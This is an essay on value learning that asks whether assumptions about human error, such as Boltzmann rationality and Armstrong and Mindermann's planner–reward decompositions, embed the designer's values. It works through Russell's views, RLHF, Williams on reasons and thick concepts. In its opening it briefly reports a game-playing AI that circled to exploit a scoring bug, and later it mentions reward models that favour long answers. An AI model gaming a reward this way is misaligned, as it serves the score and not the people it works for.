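# Do the assumptions behind value learning carry in the designer's values?

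## Why a value learner needs assumptions about human error

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Builders have the system infer its goals from evidence about people, such as their choices, answers and demonstrations of tasks, instead of writing the goals down themselves. The approach exists because hand-written goals have a poor record. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) recall an AI system that played the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. It never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles. Goals are easier to write for chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but nobody has a comparable formula for planning a city.

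People forget things, give in to temptation, misjudge odds and act on false beliefs. A system that learns goals from people's choices and takes every choice at face value will learn these lapses along with their wishes. To separate the two, it needs an account of which choices are lapses. The designer, meaning whoever settles that account, such as a researcher, company or committee, has to base it on something. The objection to value learning is that designers base it on their own values, so a system meant to find out what other people want starts with part of the answer already in it. This objection is hard to dismiss because the account of error cannot be derived from behaviour alone, however much the system observes, for reasons that are partly mathematical.

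### From behaviour to goals

The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program's builders supply a reward function, a numerical ranking of outcomes or actions, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from a record of somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. Econometricians had long been inferring preferences from choices in a similar way, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two traditions have converged on much the same mathematics. The largest real-world application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, estimated how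 travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Much of this work aims at imitation. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), distinguishes it from a larger project, in which a system learns what people care about and then pursues it more capably than they could. An imitator needs only the person's policy, a full description of what they do in every situation, including their mistakes, so it can do without a theory of error. A system meant to do better than the person has to know where the person falls short. Shah considers the need for a good model of human mistakes the main argument against the larger project.

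Armstrong and Mindermann formalise the problem by modelling a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what the person wants, and p is the rule that turns R into behaviour, called the policy π, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias, where a bias is a systematic departure from the choices that would serve the person's preferences. Any pair (p, R) that produces the observed policy is a decomposition of it. The value learner has to find the right pair from π alone.

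In practice researchers usually settle the planner beforehand. The common choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random error. The probability of an action a is proportional to exp(β × V(a)), where V(a) is the value of the action to the person, later consequences included. Written out in full,

P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ exp(β V(b)),

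with the sum running over every available option b. The number β measures how reliable the chooser is. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best one crowds out the rest. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives

ln [P(a) / P(b)] = β [V(a) − V(b)].

So anyone who knows how often a person picks *a* over *b*, and who assumes a value for β, can calculate how much more *a* is worth to that person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robotics paper, cites work that fixes β in advance and work that estimates it jointly with the reward. The paper's own method assumes that demonstrators' reliability changes once someone directs their attention to features of the task they had neglected, which is itself a simple theory of how people make mistakes.

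### One smoker, two models

The preferences a value learner infers depend heavily on the planner it assumes. In an invented example, a woman smokes on 80 per cent of evenings and abstains on the rest. If the learner models her as noisily rational with β = 1, it infers that smoking is worth ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more to her than abstaining, so an assistant that serves her inferred preferences should keep cigarettes in the house.

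Suppose instead that a compulsion makes her smoke on 70 per cent of evenings, whatever she wants, and that on the remaining 30 per cent she chooses noisily, again with β = 1. Let q be the probability that she smokes on an evening when she is free to choose. Then 0.8 = 0.7 + 0.3q, so q = 1/3, and smoking is worth ln((1/3)/(2/3)) = −0.69 to her relative to abstaining. She would rather not smoke, and the assistant should help her stop. Both models exactly fit her record of smoking on 80 per cent of evenings, but they give opposite signs for the value she places on smoking.

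Many human errors are systematic, like those in the compulsion model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a walker who heads for a vegetarian café by a route that passes a donut shop, fails to foresee that she will be tempted when she gets near it, and stops there. Her route is a poor choice whether she prefers the donuts or the café. It makes sense only if she overweights whatever is nearby and does not expect to. An observer who assumes noisy rationality cannot represent this bias. If she errs in the same direction every time, the errors do not average out, and the observer mistakes them for preferences.

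Researchers have responded with richer planners. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides these efforts into planners built by hand from knowledge of human behaviour and attempts to learn planners from data. In 2019, researchers who tried learning from data learned the planner and the reward in separate steps, and reported significant practical difficulties.

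Ten more years of data about the smoker would pin down the 80 per cent more exactly but would not settle the disagreement either. Observing her in new circumstances helps a little more. Suppose a tax raises the price of cigarettes and she now smokes on half of all evenings. The compulsion model as it stands cannot explain this, because it has her smoking on 70 per cent of evenings from compulsion alone. But it can fit the new data if we assume that the compulsion weakens when cigarettes are expensive, and takes hold on only 40 per cent of evenings. Then 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.6q, q = 1/6, and at the new price smoking is worth −1.61 to her. Under plain noisy rationality the figure is 0. Both models fit again, and they still have different implications for what the assistant should do. Evidence can refute any particular account of her compulsion, but another account will always fit. Asking her does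 not solve the problem, because her policy covers what she says as well as what she does. If she says she wishes she could stop, someone who defends the +1.39 figure can attribute her answer to politeness.

Using the noisy-rationality formula involves the same kind of choice. She abstains on 20 per cent of evenings. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, attribute this randomness to the observer's ignorance. On their reading, she does what is best for her each evening, partly for reasons that nobody else can see. Ramachandran and Amir, who brought the formula into inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, treated the randomness as error. Both readings give the same probabilities for a single choice like hers, but they call for different behaviour from the assistant. It should leave her abstentions alone if the economists' reading is right, but correct them by handing her a cigarette if they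 are errors.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

Specialists knew long before 2018 that behaviour does not fully determine the reward function, even when the planner is fixed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that adding a bonus to any reward function for arriving in certain situations, and subtracting it on leaving them, does not change behaviour. No amount of data from one environment can therefore distinguish the altered function from the original. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the same agent in two environments that work differently enough resolves this ambiguity and determines the reward up to a constant. However, this requires assuming that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices.

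Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer lacks that knowledge but has everything else, including perfect knowledge of the person's policy, so further observation could teach it nothing. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always outputs the policy. The smoker could love cigarettes, hate them or care only about stamps, and for each case some planner would produce what she does in the evenings. The theorem covers policies without randomness, but they note that their setting can imitate random ones. They compare the result to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

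Acting cautiously does not protect a system either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and the best that was possible. Whatever the system does, there is a reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have on any reward function. The system cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with what it has observed.

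Occam's razor does not rule out absurd decompositions. Scientists use it to choose a simple curve from the infinitely many that pass through any set of points, and a value learner could likewise prefer the simplest decomposition that fits. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd decompositions are the simplest or nearly the simplest, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

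In the indifferent pair, the smoker wants nothing, so every outcome has reward zero, and her planner just outputs her policy. In the fully rational pair, she receives a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, so none of her actions are mistakes. In the fully anti-rational pair, she receives −1 for whatever she does, and her planner always picks the worst option.

Each of the three decompositions consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. Every decomposition, including the shortest, already contains the policy, because applying the planner p to the reward function R produces it. The shortest program for the shortest pair can therefore be turned into a program for any of the three by adding a short routine that runs p on R and builds the new pair from the resulting policy. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest decomposition.

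A more troubling decomposition comes from reversing the signs of both halves of one that people would find sensible. The reward function becomes its negative, and the planner now treats every reward function as the old planner treated its opposite. The two reversals cancel, so the policy is unchanged. In the smoker's case, smoking is now worth −1.39 to her, and she picks options with probability proportional to exp(−V), so worse options attract her more. She still smokes on 80 per cent of evenings. The reversal adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer the reward function that describes what she wants over its negative.

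Armstrong and Mindermann prove all this only for reasonable programming languages, meaning those that can briefly express operations like negating a function or finding a maximum. They need this condition because complexity depends on the language, and one could design a language so that the sensible decomposition has the code "0" and everything else has an enormously long code. They also sketch a proof that adding running time to the measure of simplicity does not help.

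Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible ways of decomposing human behaviour into preferences and rationality are more complex than absurd ones. They support this with an informal argument. A sensible decomposition has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. It has to explain, for instance, why thinking of an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgments about rationality that vary between cultures and individuals. And thousands of years of thought about human rationality have produced no simple recipe for inferring preferences from behaviour.

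These arguments show that a sensible decomposition is long and hard to find. They don't show that it is longer than the shortest program for the policy, as the conjecture requires, because human behaviour is complicated too. If brains contain something like a set of wants and a flawed mechanism for pursuing them, the shortest description of the behaviour might include those parts, and the three absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. The conjecture therefore remains open. The result about reversed signs holds whether or not the conjecture is true, because the proof doesn't determine which of the two signs has the shorter program. That result matters because a value learner does the most damage when it gets the sign wrong.

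### Normative assumptions

If neither observation nor simplicity picks out the right way to decompose behaviour into a planner and a reward function, a value learner needs a further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. It is about the reward function or the planner, can't be learned from observation, and directs the system towards good decompositions. Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* defines such assumptions more precisely as those that distinguish between planner–reward pairs that generate the same policy. One example is "A compulsion accounts for 70 per cent of her evenings". Another is "She has no compulsion and β = 1", though it looks more like a technical default than a claim about what is good for anyone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak normative assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient.

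A normative assumption resembles a prior in Bayesian statistics, which is the belief an investigator holds before seeing the data, but enough data can remove almost all of a prior's influence and cannot do the same to a normative assumption. Suppose a designer initially believes that the woman smokes on half of her evenings, as firmly as if he had watched ten evenings and seen her smoke on five. He then observes 1,000 evenings, and she smokes on 800. His estimate becomes (5 + 800)/(10 + 1,000), or 79.7 per cent. A colleague who started at 90 per cent with the same firmness ends at 80.1 per cent, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 0.4.

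Suppose the designer puts odds of 9 to 1 on plain noisy rationality against the compulsion. Bayes' rule multiplies his odds by the probability of the record under noisy rationality divided by its probability under the compulsion model. The two models assign the same probability to every possible record of the woman's evenings, so the ratio is 1 and his odds stay at 9 to 1 however many evenings he observes. The colleague who began at 1 to 9 stays there too. If they average the two models by their odds, treating the two scales as comparable, smoking is worth +1.18 to her on the designer's figures and −0.49 on his colleague's. The same data will therefore lead the designer to build an assistant that buys her cigarettes and his colleague to build one that hides them.

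## The objection, premise by premise

Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng, believes that value learning frees designers from having to choose anyone's values. He defended that belief in an exchange with Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine Noema. In his April 2024 essay *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels objected to talk of aligning AI with human values because people have never agreed on one conception of the good life. Russell replied that nobody he knew of in the field thought there was a single universal set of values to put into a machine. Gardels published the reply in *Human-Compatible AI*, along with a passage from Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*.

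In that passage Russell answers people who ask whose values he plans to put in, and what entitles well-off Western scientists to decide. He plans to put in nobody's, because he considers "putting in values" a mistake, since getting them exactly right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He wants the machine to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and to treat its predictions as uncertain and incomplete. This would require billions of separate models, which Russell considers feasible because Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. He chooses the word "preferences" over "values" because to him it "seems to steer clear of judgmental preconceptions about morality".

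Russell also thinks this approach copes with disagreement between cultures. Suppose an AI maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, where a person's utility measures how desirable an outcome is to them. If its action affects only Chinese people, their preferences will decide the matter, and the same goes for Americans. If it affects both and they want different things, any decision-maker would have to make trade-offs. But Russell limits how much weight a deeply held religious belief can get. If it requires killing you, he says, we would hold that your right to life trumps it every time.

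A sum of utilities contains no such cap. If a million believers each gain a thousandth of what the victim loses, the sum favours the killing by a thousand to one. Russell may only mean that sums like this never arise in practice. But adding utilities can't guarantee that the victim's loss will outweigh the believers' gains "every time". If he means that literally, he has added a right to life to what the machines learn about people's preferences, though few people would object to that value.

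The objection to value learning concerns how the machine determines which of a person's choices were mistakes. It arises before any of the issues above, and would apply even if the machine had only one person to serve.

### Five steps

The objection can be set out as an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. A system cannot infer a person's preferences from behaviour without an assumption about how that person errs.
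2. Behaviour does not settle which assumption about error is right.
3. Choosing one of these assumptions is a value judgment.
4. The designer makes the choice.
5. So the designer's value judgment shapes what the system takes people to want.

The same steps occur in ordinary chatbot training, where companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will favour, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions that reward models tend to score long answers above good ones. Perhaps raters reward informative answers, which happen to be longer, and the reward model has learned to reward length rather than informativeness. Or perhaps the raters themselves have a "preference or bias" for length even when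 quality is the same.

An experiment could separate the first explanation from the second by showing raters pairs of answers that contain the same information at different lengths and checking whether they still pick the longer one. If they do, length sways them, and the company has to decide whether they like long answers, in which case the chatbot should write them, or whether length fools them, in which case the company should correct for it. More ratings will measure the effect more precisely but won't answer that question, so somebody at the company will have to, perhaps by leaving the software as it is.

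The forum post *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* objects that programmers who correct an error in a value-learning system "are often injecting their own preferences into it". "Often" is a fair hedge, because some corrections repair plain faults, such as a reward model that scores text by its length instead of its information.

### The need for an assumption

Russell accepts something close to the first premise. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), the host put Armstrong and Mindermann's result to him. He replied that it is logically possible that Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every chess game he played, but was so irrational that he kept playing the best moves he could find, and so bad at showing his feelings that he celebrated when he won. Russell, who traces the idea to the philosopher Donald Davidson, thinks that taking it seriously makes the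 word "preference" meaningless. We could not meaningfully say that a player wanted to win if he resigned whenever he could win in one move. But Russell grants that "we have to make some assumptions", and favours one he calls minimal rationality, which is that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. He suggests that he and Armstrong differ mainly in how much the other possibilities worry them.

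Nor can a machine avoid the assumption by starting out unsure of what people want. Russell makes much of such uncertainty. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he proposes machines that begin with a probability distribution over what the human might want and revise it as they watch her. To revise it, a machine has to know how probable her behaviour would be if she wanted one thing and how probable if she wanted another. Armstrong and Mindermann write the quantity it needs as

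P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all the planners p she might have. The last term, P(p), says how likely each planner is. Without it the left-hand side has no value, and the machine cannot begin to revise anything. Russell's own guarantees carry a condition of this kind. One result he reports, that a machine built this way will do the human no harm on balance, holds only under certain assumptions about the probabilities the machine starts with.

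### Can an experiment settle it?

The second premise, that behaviour leaves the assumption open, rests on the theorems of Armstrong and Mindermann. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports it on a narrower problem and also shows a limit to it. The paper considers a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, but may misperceive them. The observer sees only the choices. For example, a diner who remembers half of her bad meals as good ones will think that a restaurant serving good meals 40 per cent of the time does so 70 per cent of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7). She will choose restaurants exactly as an accurate diner would in a town where that restaurant really managed 70 per cent and the others' rates were raised by the same formula. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two diners produce identical patterns of choice over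 any length of time, so an observer who starts with even odds that she is biased will still have even odds after a thousand dinners.

They also show that an observer who interferes can do better, at least with confirmation bias, which they model as a tendency to discount bad results more heavily the surer one already is. The observer arranges a run of failures for an option that the user already trusts. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user keeps choosing it. If the user was confident enough at the start and the run is long enough, the observer can tell from her next choice whether she is biased, with an error rate below a level fixed in advance. The method is less useful for detecting biases that do not depend on the user's beliefs, and it reveals nothing about some of them.

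Experiments can settle some disputes about error, and a designer who guesses when a test was possible is responsible for the guess. But the test works because the proof stipulates that both users want good results and follow the same rule for choosing, which leaves open only whether one of them misperceives. A diner who kept returning to a failing restaurant out of loyalty to its owner would look the same as the biased one. To call her biased, the observer must already have ruled out loyalty. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already accounts for experiments, since a policy covers the situations an experimenter sets up.

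Evidence of how people reach their decisions might reveal more about what they want. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper describes Alice, who is playing poker with a very strong hand against Bob, whose confident manner suggests that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She calls his bet. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and trust his manner. Her call fits both explanations, but we might be able to tell which is right if we could see how she decided. A money-maximiser would work out her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while a flatterer would judge it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half.

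Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the parts of the procedure mean what their labels suggest, and brains have no labels, so someone has to decide which pattern of activity is an estimate of winning and which is a wish. Their theorems don't prove that such decisions are as unconstrained as the choice of a planner. The premise is therefore secure for behaviour, including speech, but less certain for a science of the brain that doesn't exist yet.

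### Hume and the physicist

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

The comparison with Hume suits the reward function's role in the machine, which will treat the function as a statement of what it ought to bring about. The comparison is less apt when the function is meant to describe a person. "She wants to stop smoking" looks like a claim about her psychology, whose truth doesn't depend on whether she ought to stop. If so, the theorem describes a gap between two kinds of fact, what she does and what she wants. This is Hume's gap only if deciding what she really wants already involves deciding what is good for her, which is close to what the third premise asserts. Using Hume's argument to establish that premise would therefore assume most of it.

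A defender of value learning might answer that all learning depends on assumptions that data cannot confirm, such as that the future will resemble the past, and nobody concludes from this that physicists impose their values on what they study. Armstrong and Mindermann's way of building absurd decompositions also works in physics. A physicist with a complete record of events could explain them by laws acting on a starting state, or by the single "law" that exactly those events occur. The sham law is hardly longer than the shortest description of the events, for the same reason that the absurd accounts of the smoker are so short. If this doesn't make physics arbitrary, the defender says, it shouldn't make value learning arbitrary either.

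Part of the answer is that physicists can usually expose a sham law by running a new experiment. But if the sham law came with a correct list of the results of every possible experiment, an engineer who relied on it would do everything that an engineer with the real laws would do, and her bridges would stand up just as well. The choice between the two theories would matter to our understanding of the world but not to the bridge. The rival accounts of the smoker also agree about everything she does, but designers who accepted different accounts would build opposite assistants. So in value learning, unlike in physics, assumptions that no experiment could test determine what gets built.

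The defender is still right that an assumption can be untestable without being a value judgment. For example, we can't test the assumption that the future will resemble the past, but it implies nothing about how anyone should live. So showing that behaviour doesn't determine the account of error doesn't show that values determine it. Russell's remarks about Kasparov suggest that the meaning of the word "preference" might do so instead. If minimal rationality is part of what it means to prefer something, then a designer who assumes it has made no value judgment, any more than one who assumes that bachelors are unmarried.

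### Whose judgment it is

The fourth premise, that the designer makes the choice, is true by definition if "designer" means whoever settles the assumptions. Leaving a setting at its default value settles it too. The definition does conceal how many people may be involved. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to stop chatbots from picking up their raters' biases. In standard RLHF the reliability parameter β is the same for every comparison. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a given choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

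β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a rating begins to lose much of its influence and k controls how sharply it does so. Take k = 10 and θ = 0.5 for illustration. A rating with a 20 per cent chance of being biased gets a β of 0.95, and one with a 90 per cent chance gets 0.02, so the reward model practically ignores it.

Horter and colleagues relied on others to decide what counts as a bias. One of their two datasets has 205 multiple-choice questions, each with a correct answer, covering eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy. Its makers wrote it with a psychologist's help. The researchers chose the k and θ that made the model best at telling correct answers from biased ones. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to catch cases where the language model had the direction of the bias backwards. Even if a researcher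 on the project thought it reasonable to sit through a dull film because she had paid for the ticket, her opinion would not affect the reward model, because the answer key treats that reasoning as a fallacy.

The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion has a problem, because a designer can choose an assumption that doesn't express the designer's own values, just as judges apply statutes they would have voted against. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) lists sources of normative assumptions other than the designer. Some assumptions are part of how almost everyone understands other people's minds, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. Others come from the people whose preferences the machine is learning, who may think their moral values should outrank their tastes, or may want to be rid of their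 unconscious prejudices.

One remark by Armstrong and Mindermann seems to point the other way. They write that, given a person's complete policy, a decomposition of it provides additional information about the cultural background, personality and past of whoever made the decomposition. They reason that the policy leaves many choices open, and that how someone makes those choices reveals something about how they think. You could tell which of two designers had built the smoker's assistant by checking whether it bought cigarettes. Armstrong and Mindermann add that letting people assess their own rationality is not a simple solution, because the way someone presents the question can change a person's answer.

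The remark is right about designers who rely on their own judgment. When a designer relies on someone else's, the traces are mostly of that person's values, or a profession's. But some of the designer's own remain, because the designer has to pick the authority and decide how far to follow it. Horter and colleagues' other dataset covers 30 biases, and they left out its examples of stereotyping because they counted it as a social bias rather than a cognitive one. They used their own judgment in drawing that distinction, even if it is a sensible one. So the conclusion should be that a value judgment the designer has selected, and may or may not share, shapes what the system infers people want. This is weaker than the original conclusion, but it still contradicts Russell's claim that nobody puts any values into the system.

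### What "smuggling" adds

Critics often say that designers smuggle in their own values. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that AI's technical talk of utility functions and value functions "begins to smuggle in notions about what values are". Russell moved from "values" to "preferences" to avoid moral preconceptions, but a critic of this kind would reply that "preferences" brings its own theory, in which everything that matters to a person can be ranked on one scale.

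Smuggling a value in means building it in when the people affected can't see it, or presenting a judgment as a technical result. A designer can build in a value without doing either. Horter and colleagues write that they "assume that people hold true preferences" which bias may obscure, and they name the datasets that define bias for them, so anyone who disagrees can see which assumptions to dispute. Those assumptions still shape what the reward model learns, just as they would if left unstated.

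The charge of smuggling fits the ordinary fixed β better. A single constant for every rater and every question treats all departures from preference as random noise, and most people who see it in a formula will take it for a piece of statistics. But smuggling is deliberate, and many engineers who use the constant have probably never thought of it as a judgment about anyone, so "unnoticed" may be the fairer word. Designers could answer the charge of smuggling by being candid about their systems, but the objection itself needs a different remedy, because candour would not affect the five-step argument.

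That argument lacks a defence of its third premise. The first two premises are secure, apart from the reservation about brains, and the fourth is true by definition. If identifying a mistake is a matter of psychology, or of what "preference" means, then designers make many untestable assumptions, but none of them has to be about values. If it is a value judgment, the reworded conclusion follows, and how much it matters depends on how many such judgments a value learner needs, how widely people share them, and who makes them.

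## When calling a choice a mistake is a value judgment

The third premise of the objection is that choosing an assumption about error is a value judgment. This is true of some errors but not others, because people call a choice a mistake for three different reasons. The person may have acted on a false belief. She may have had the facts and still failed to do what her own aims required. Or the choice may have been bad for her, whatever she believed or wanted. A choice can easily be a mistake in one of these senses but not another. For example, a woman who boards the wrong train and meets her future husband on it acted on a false belief, but the choice did her a lot of good.

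Judging that a choice was bad for someone requires a view of what is good for people. If designers had to make only judgments of this kind, the premise that identifying mistakes takes value judgments would clearly be true. It would seem false if they only had to spot false beliefs. Most of the cases that matter for value learning are harder to classify.

### From petrol to fasting

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams thinks the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he believes he has one. If he drinks it, he acts rationally given his false belief. An observer who assumed the man knew what he was drinking would conclude that he likes petrol.

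We can tell that this is an error from what the bottle contains and whether the man would still drink from it if somebody told him. The designer's opinion of gin doesn't matter. But how far the correction should go is still a judgment. Suppose the man would also give up gin if he read enough about liver disease. Williams holds that a fact someone doesn't know gives him a reason to act only if its bearing on the action is fairly close and immediate, and he declines to say exactly where the line falls. A value learner that corrects for ignorance needs such a line. If its designer includes facts that bear only remotely on a choice, the system may infer that people want little of what they choose.

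A shopper buys things for £17, £14 and £17, adds them up to £58 and hands over the money. She knew all the prices and was trying to pay what she owed, but failed because she added them wrongly. The obvious test is to show her the correct total, £48. A commenter on the forum post *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* proposes the same test for people who pass up a chance to make money: if they take it once you point it out, they probably hadn't noticed it. The commenter adds that it can be hard to work out what someone has noticed, since they may have seen the chance long ago, taken a better one and forgotten.

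If the shopper takes her £10 back, she made a mistake by her own standards. If she declines it, she may be generous, embarrassed or in a hurry, or she may think that checking bills isn't worth the trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss research that treats people as making the best use of limited thinking time. On this view, many apparent errors are sensible ways to save effort. They consider the approach extremely difficult to apply in practice, partly because it assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they are not. But how much the shopper values her attention is another fact about her, so the designer doesn't need a view on thrift.

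Small children fail at their own aims in a way that is even harder to dispute. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a test in which a child chooses between a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and receives the one she does not point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats even though they understand the rule, and nobody would infer from this that they prefer having two.

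Unlike errors in arithmetic, many of the biases psychologists study are shifts in choice between situations that ought to be equivalent, and somebody has to decide which situations those are. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong points out that nobody thinks him inconsistent for preferring cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch. He then imagines three versions of an experiment on what people will pay for a product. In the first, people hear a random number beforehand and offer more if it is high. In the second, the seller compliments or insults them, and they offer more if complimented. The third is the same as the second, except that the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world. The behaviour is alike in all three, but Armstrong would call the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public compliment perfectly rational, with the private compliment somewhere in between.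 He concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what shouldn't matter.

The person making the choice may hold such a theory herself. If a buyer agrees that a random number should not influence what she pays, then she makes a mistake by her own standards when it does. But many people have no settled view about compliments, so the designer has to supply one. A reader of Armstrong's essay makes a similar point about "money pumps", sequences of trades that leave an inconsistent chooser steadily poorer. Economists treat these as proof of irrationality, but someone who greatly enjoyed making the trades would just be paying for that enjoyment.

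The smoker is a harder case than the shopper because there may be no equivalent of a correct total to show her. It would help to know whether she is wrong about the risks, or whether she has thrown her cigarettes away every Sunday for a year. But suppose she knows the risks, wants a cigarette in the evening and wishes in the morning that she hadn't had one. Her aims conflict, so whichever she follows, she fails the other. Williams would have her deliberate about which matters more to her. If she then decided against smoking, lighting up would be a mistake by her own standards, and the designer would not be imposing any values by calling it one.

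However, Williams defines deliberation broadly. It includes vividly imagining an outcome, which can create or extinguish desires, and he sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He regards this vagueness as a merit in a theory of practical reasoning. A designer can't leave it vague, because the smoker might reach one answer after an evening's thought and the opposite one after a month in a clinic. Deciding how much reflection counts, and in what surroundings, may therefore mean deciding whether she wants to smoke.

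The last case is a religious believer who fasts until he is ill. Here too, some facts could show that he is mistaken without any appeal to the designer's values. He may not realise how ill he will become. His religion may excuse the sick, in which case he is misapplying a rule he accepts. But if he knows the risk, understands the rule correctly and still stands by the fast after thorough reflection, the only remaining reason to call it a mistake is the claim that fasting is bad for him.

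Williams discusses a similar person, who needs medicine but consistently denies any interest in his health. Williams thinks that when we say this person has a reason to take it, we usually suspect that at some level he must want to be well. If we drop that suspicion and still call him irrational, Williams considers the accusation "bluff". We can sensibly call him imprudent, or say that things would be better if he took the medicine, but then we are openly criticizing what he cares about. By the same reasoning, a designer who classifies the believer's fast as irrational presents a disagreement about how to live as a finding about the believer's mind.

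Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, finds Williams's argument "perplexingly weak" on the standard interpretations and lists many flaws that others have noticed, although he believes everyone has misread it. If Williams is wrong, people can have reasons unconnected to any of their aims, and the believer may have a reason to eat. But to build that reason into a machine, the designer would still have to decide what is worth caring about, which is a value judgment even if it is correct.

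An atheist designer can also call the fast a mistake because it rests on a false belief. The man fasts because he believes that God wants him to, and if there is no God, he is wrong about the facts, like the man with the petrol. But a chemist can test the bottle, while there is no test for God that believers and atheists would both accept. So even correcting false beliefs, which looked free of values, depends on which beliefs the designer is prepared to call false. A view about God's existence isn't exactly a value judgment, but it is the designer's view rather than the believer's, and it can change what the machine does to the believer as much as a value judgment can.

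### Words that describe and judge at once

"Bias", "compulsion" and "irrational" sound like terms from psychology, but people also use them to criticise. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example, because it describes a fairly specific way of behaving and also condemns it. "Bad" is thin, because it condemns but describes almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the term to a 1985 book by Williams, who held that thick concepts are both "guided by the world", meaning that the facts determine whether they apply, and "action-guiding", meaning that when they apply, somebody often has a reason to act. The entry's examples of thick concepts include "imprudent" and "gullible", everyday words for people who choose or believe badly.

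Hilary Putnam and others have used thick concepts to argue against a sharp line between facts and values. If they are right, and if "bias" is a thick concept, then a psychologist's report of a bias already includes a value judgment, before the designer adds any of their own.

Philippa Foot argued that you can't consistently accept that a remark caused offence by indicating a lack of respect but deny that it was rude. If she is right, a plain description can commit you to a criticism. The common reply uses words whose values many people reject, such as "lewd". You can agree that somebody's behaviour was an overt sexual display without condemning it, and if you call it "lewd", you can put the word in scare quotes. In the same way, a researcher could call a certain pattern of choice a "bias" without disapproving of it.

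Scientists often call something biased without meaning that it is bad. Statisticians call a method of estimation biased if it errs in one direction on average, and they sometimes choose a biased method on purpose because its errors are smaller overall.

Philosophers disagree about whether a thick word's evaluation is part of its meaning or only of its customary use. In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, Pekka Väyrynen describes the first position as the standard view. *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* defends that position against him, on the ground that many thick concepts entail evaluations. In a contribution to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kevin Reuter and a co-author describe experiments with which they have tried to settle the question. They have people consider a sentence that uses the word and then withdraws the evaluation. If the evaluation is only something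 speakers usually hint at, withdrawing it should not produce a contradiction.

"The estimate was biased, but there was nothing wrong with it" sounds natural. "She was irrational to do it, and I don't mean that as a criticism" sounds strained, and "it was a mistake, but there was nothing wrong with it" sounds worse. "Compulsion" falls somewhere between "biased" and "irrational". Armstrong observes that people classify small, isolated preferences as quirks or compulsions, and feel that they could lose them without changing much about who they are. A stamp collector's urge to complete a set may be as strong and as isolated as a smoker's craving. Whether we call the collector's urge a compulsion probably depends partly on how worthwhile we think stamp collecting is.

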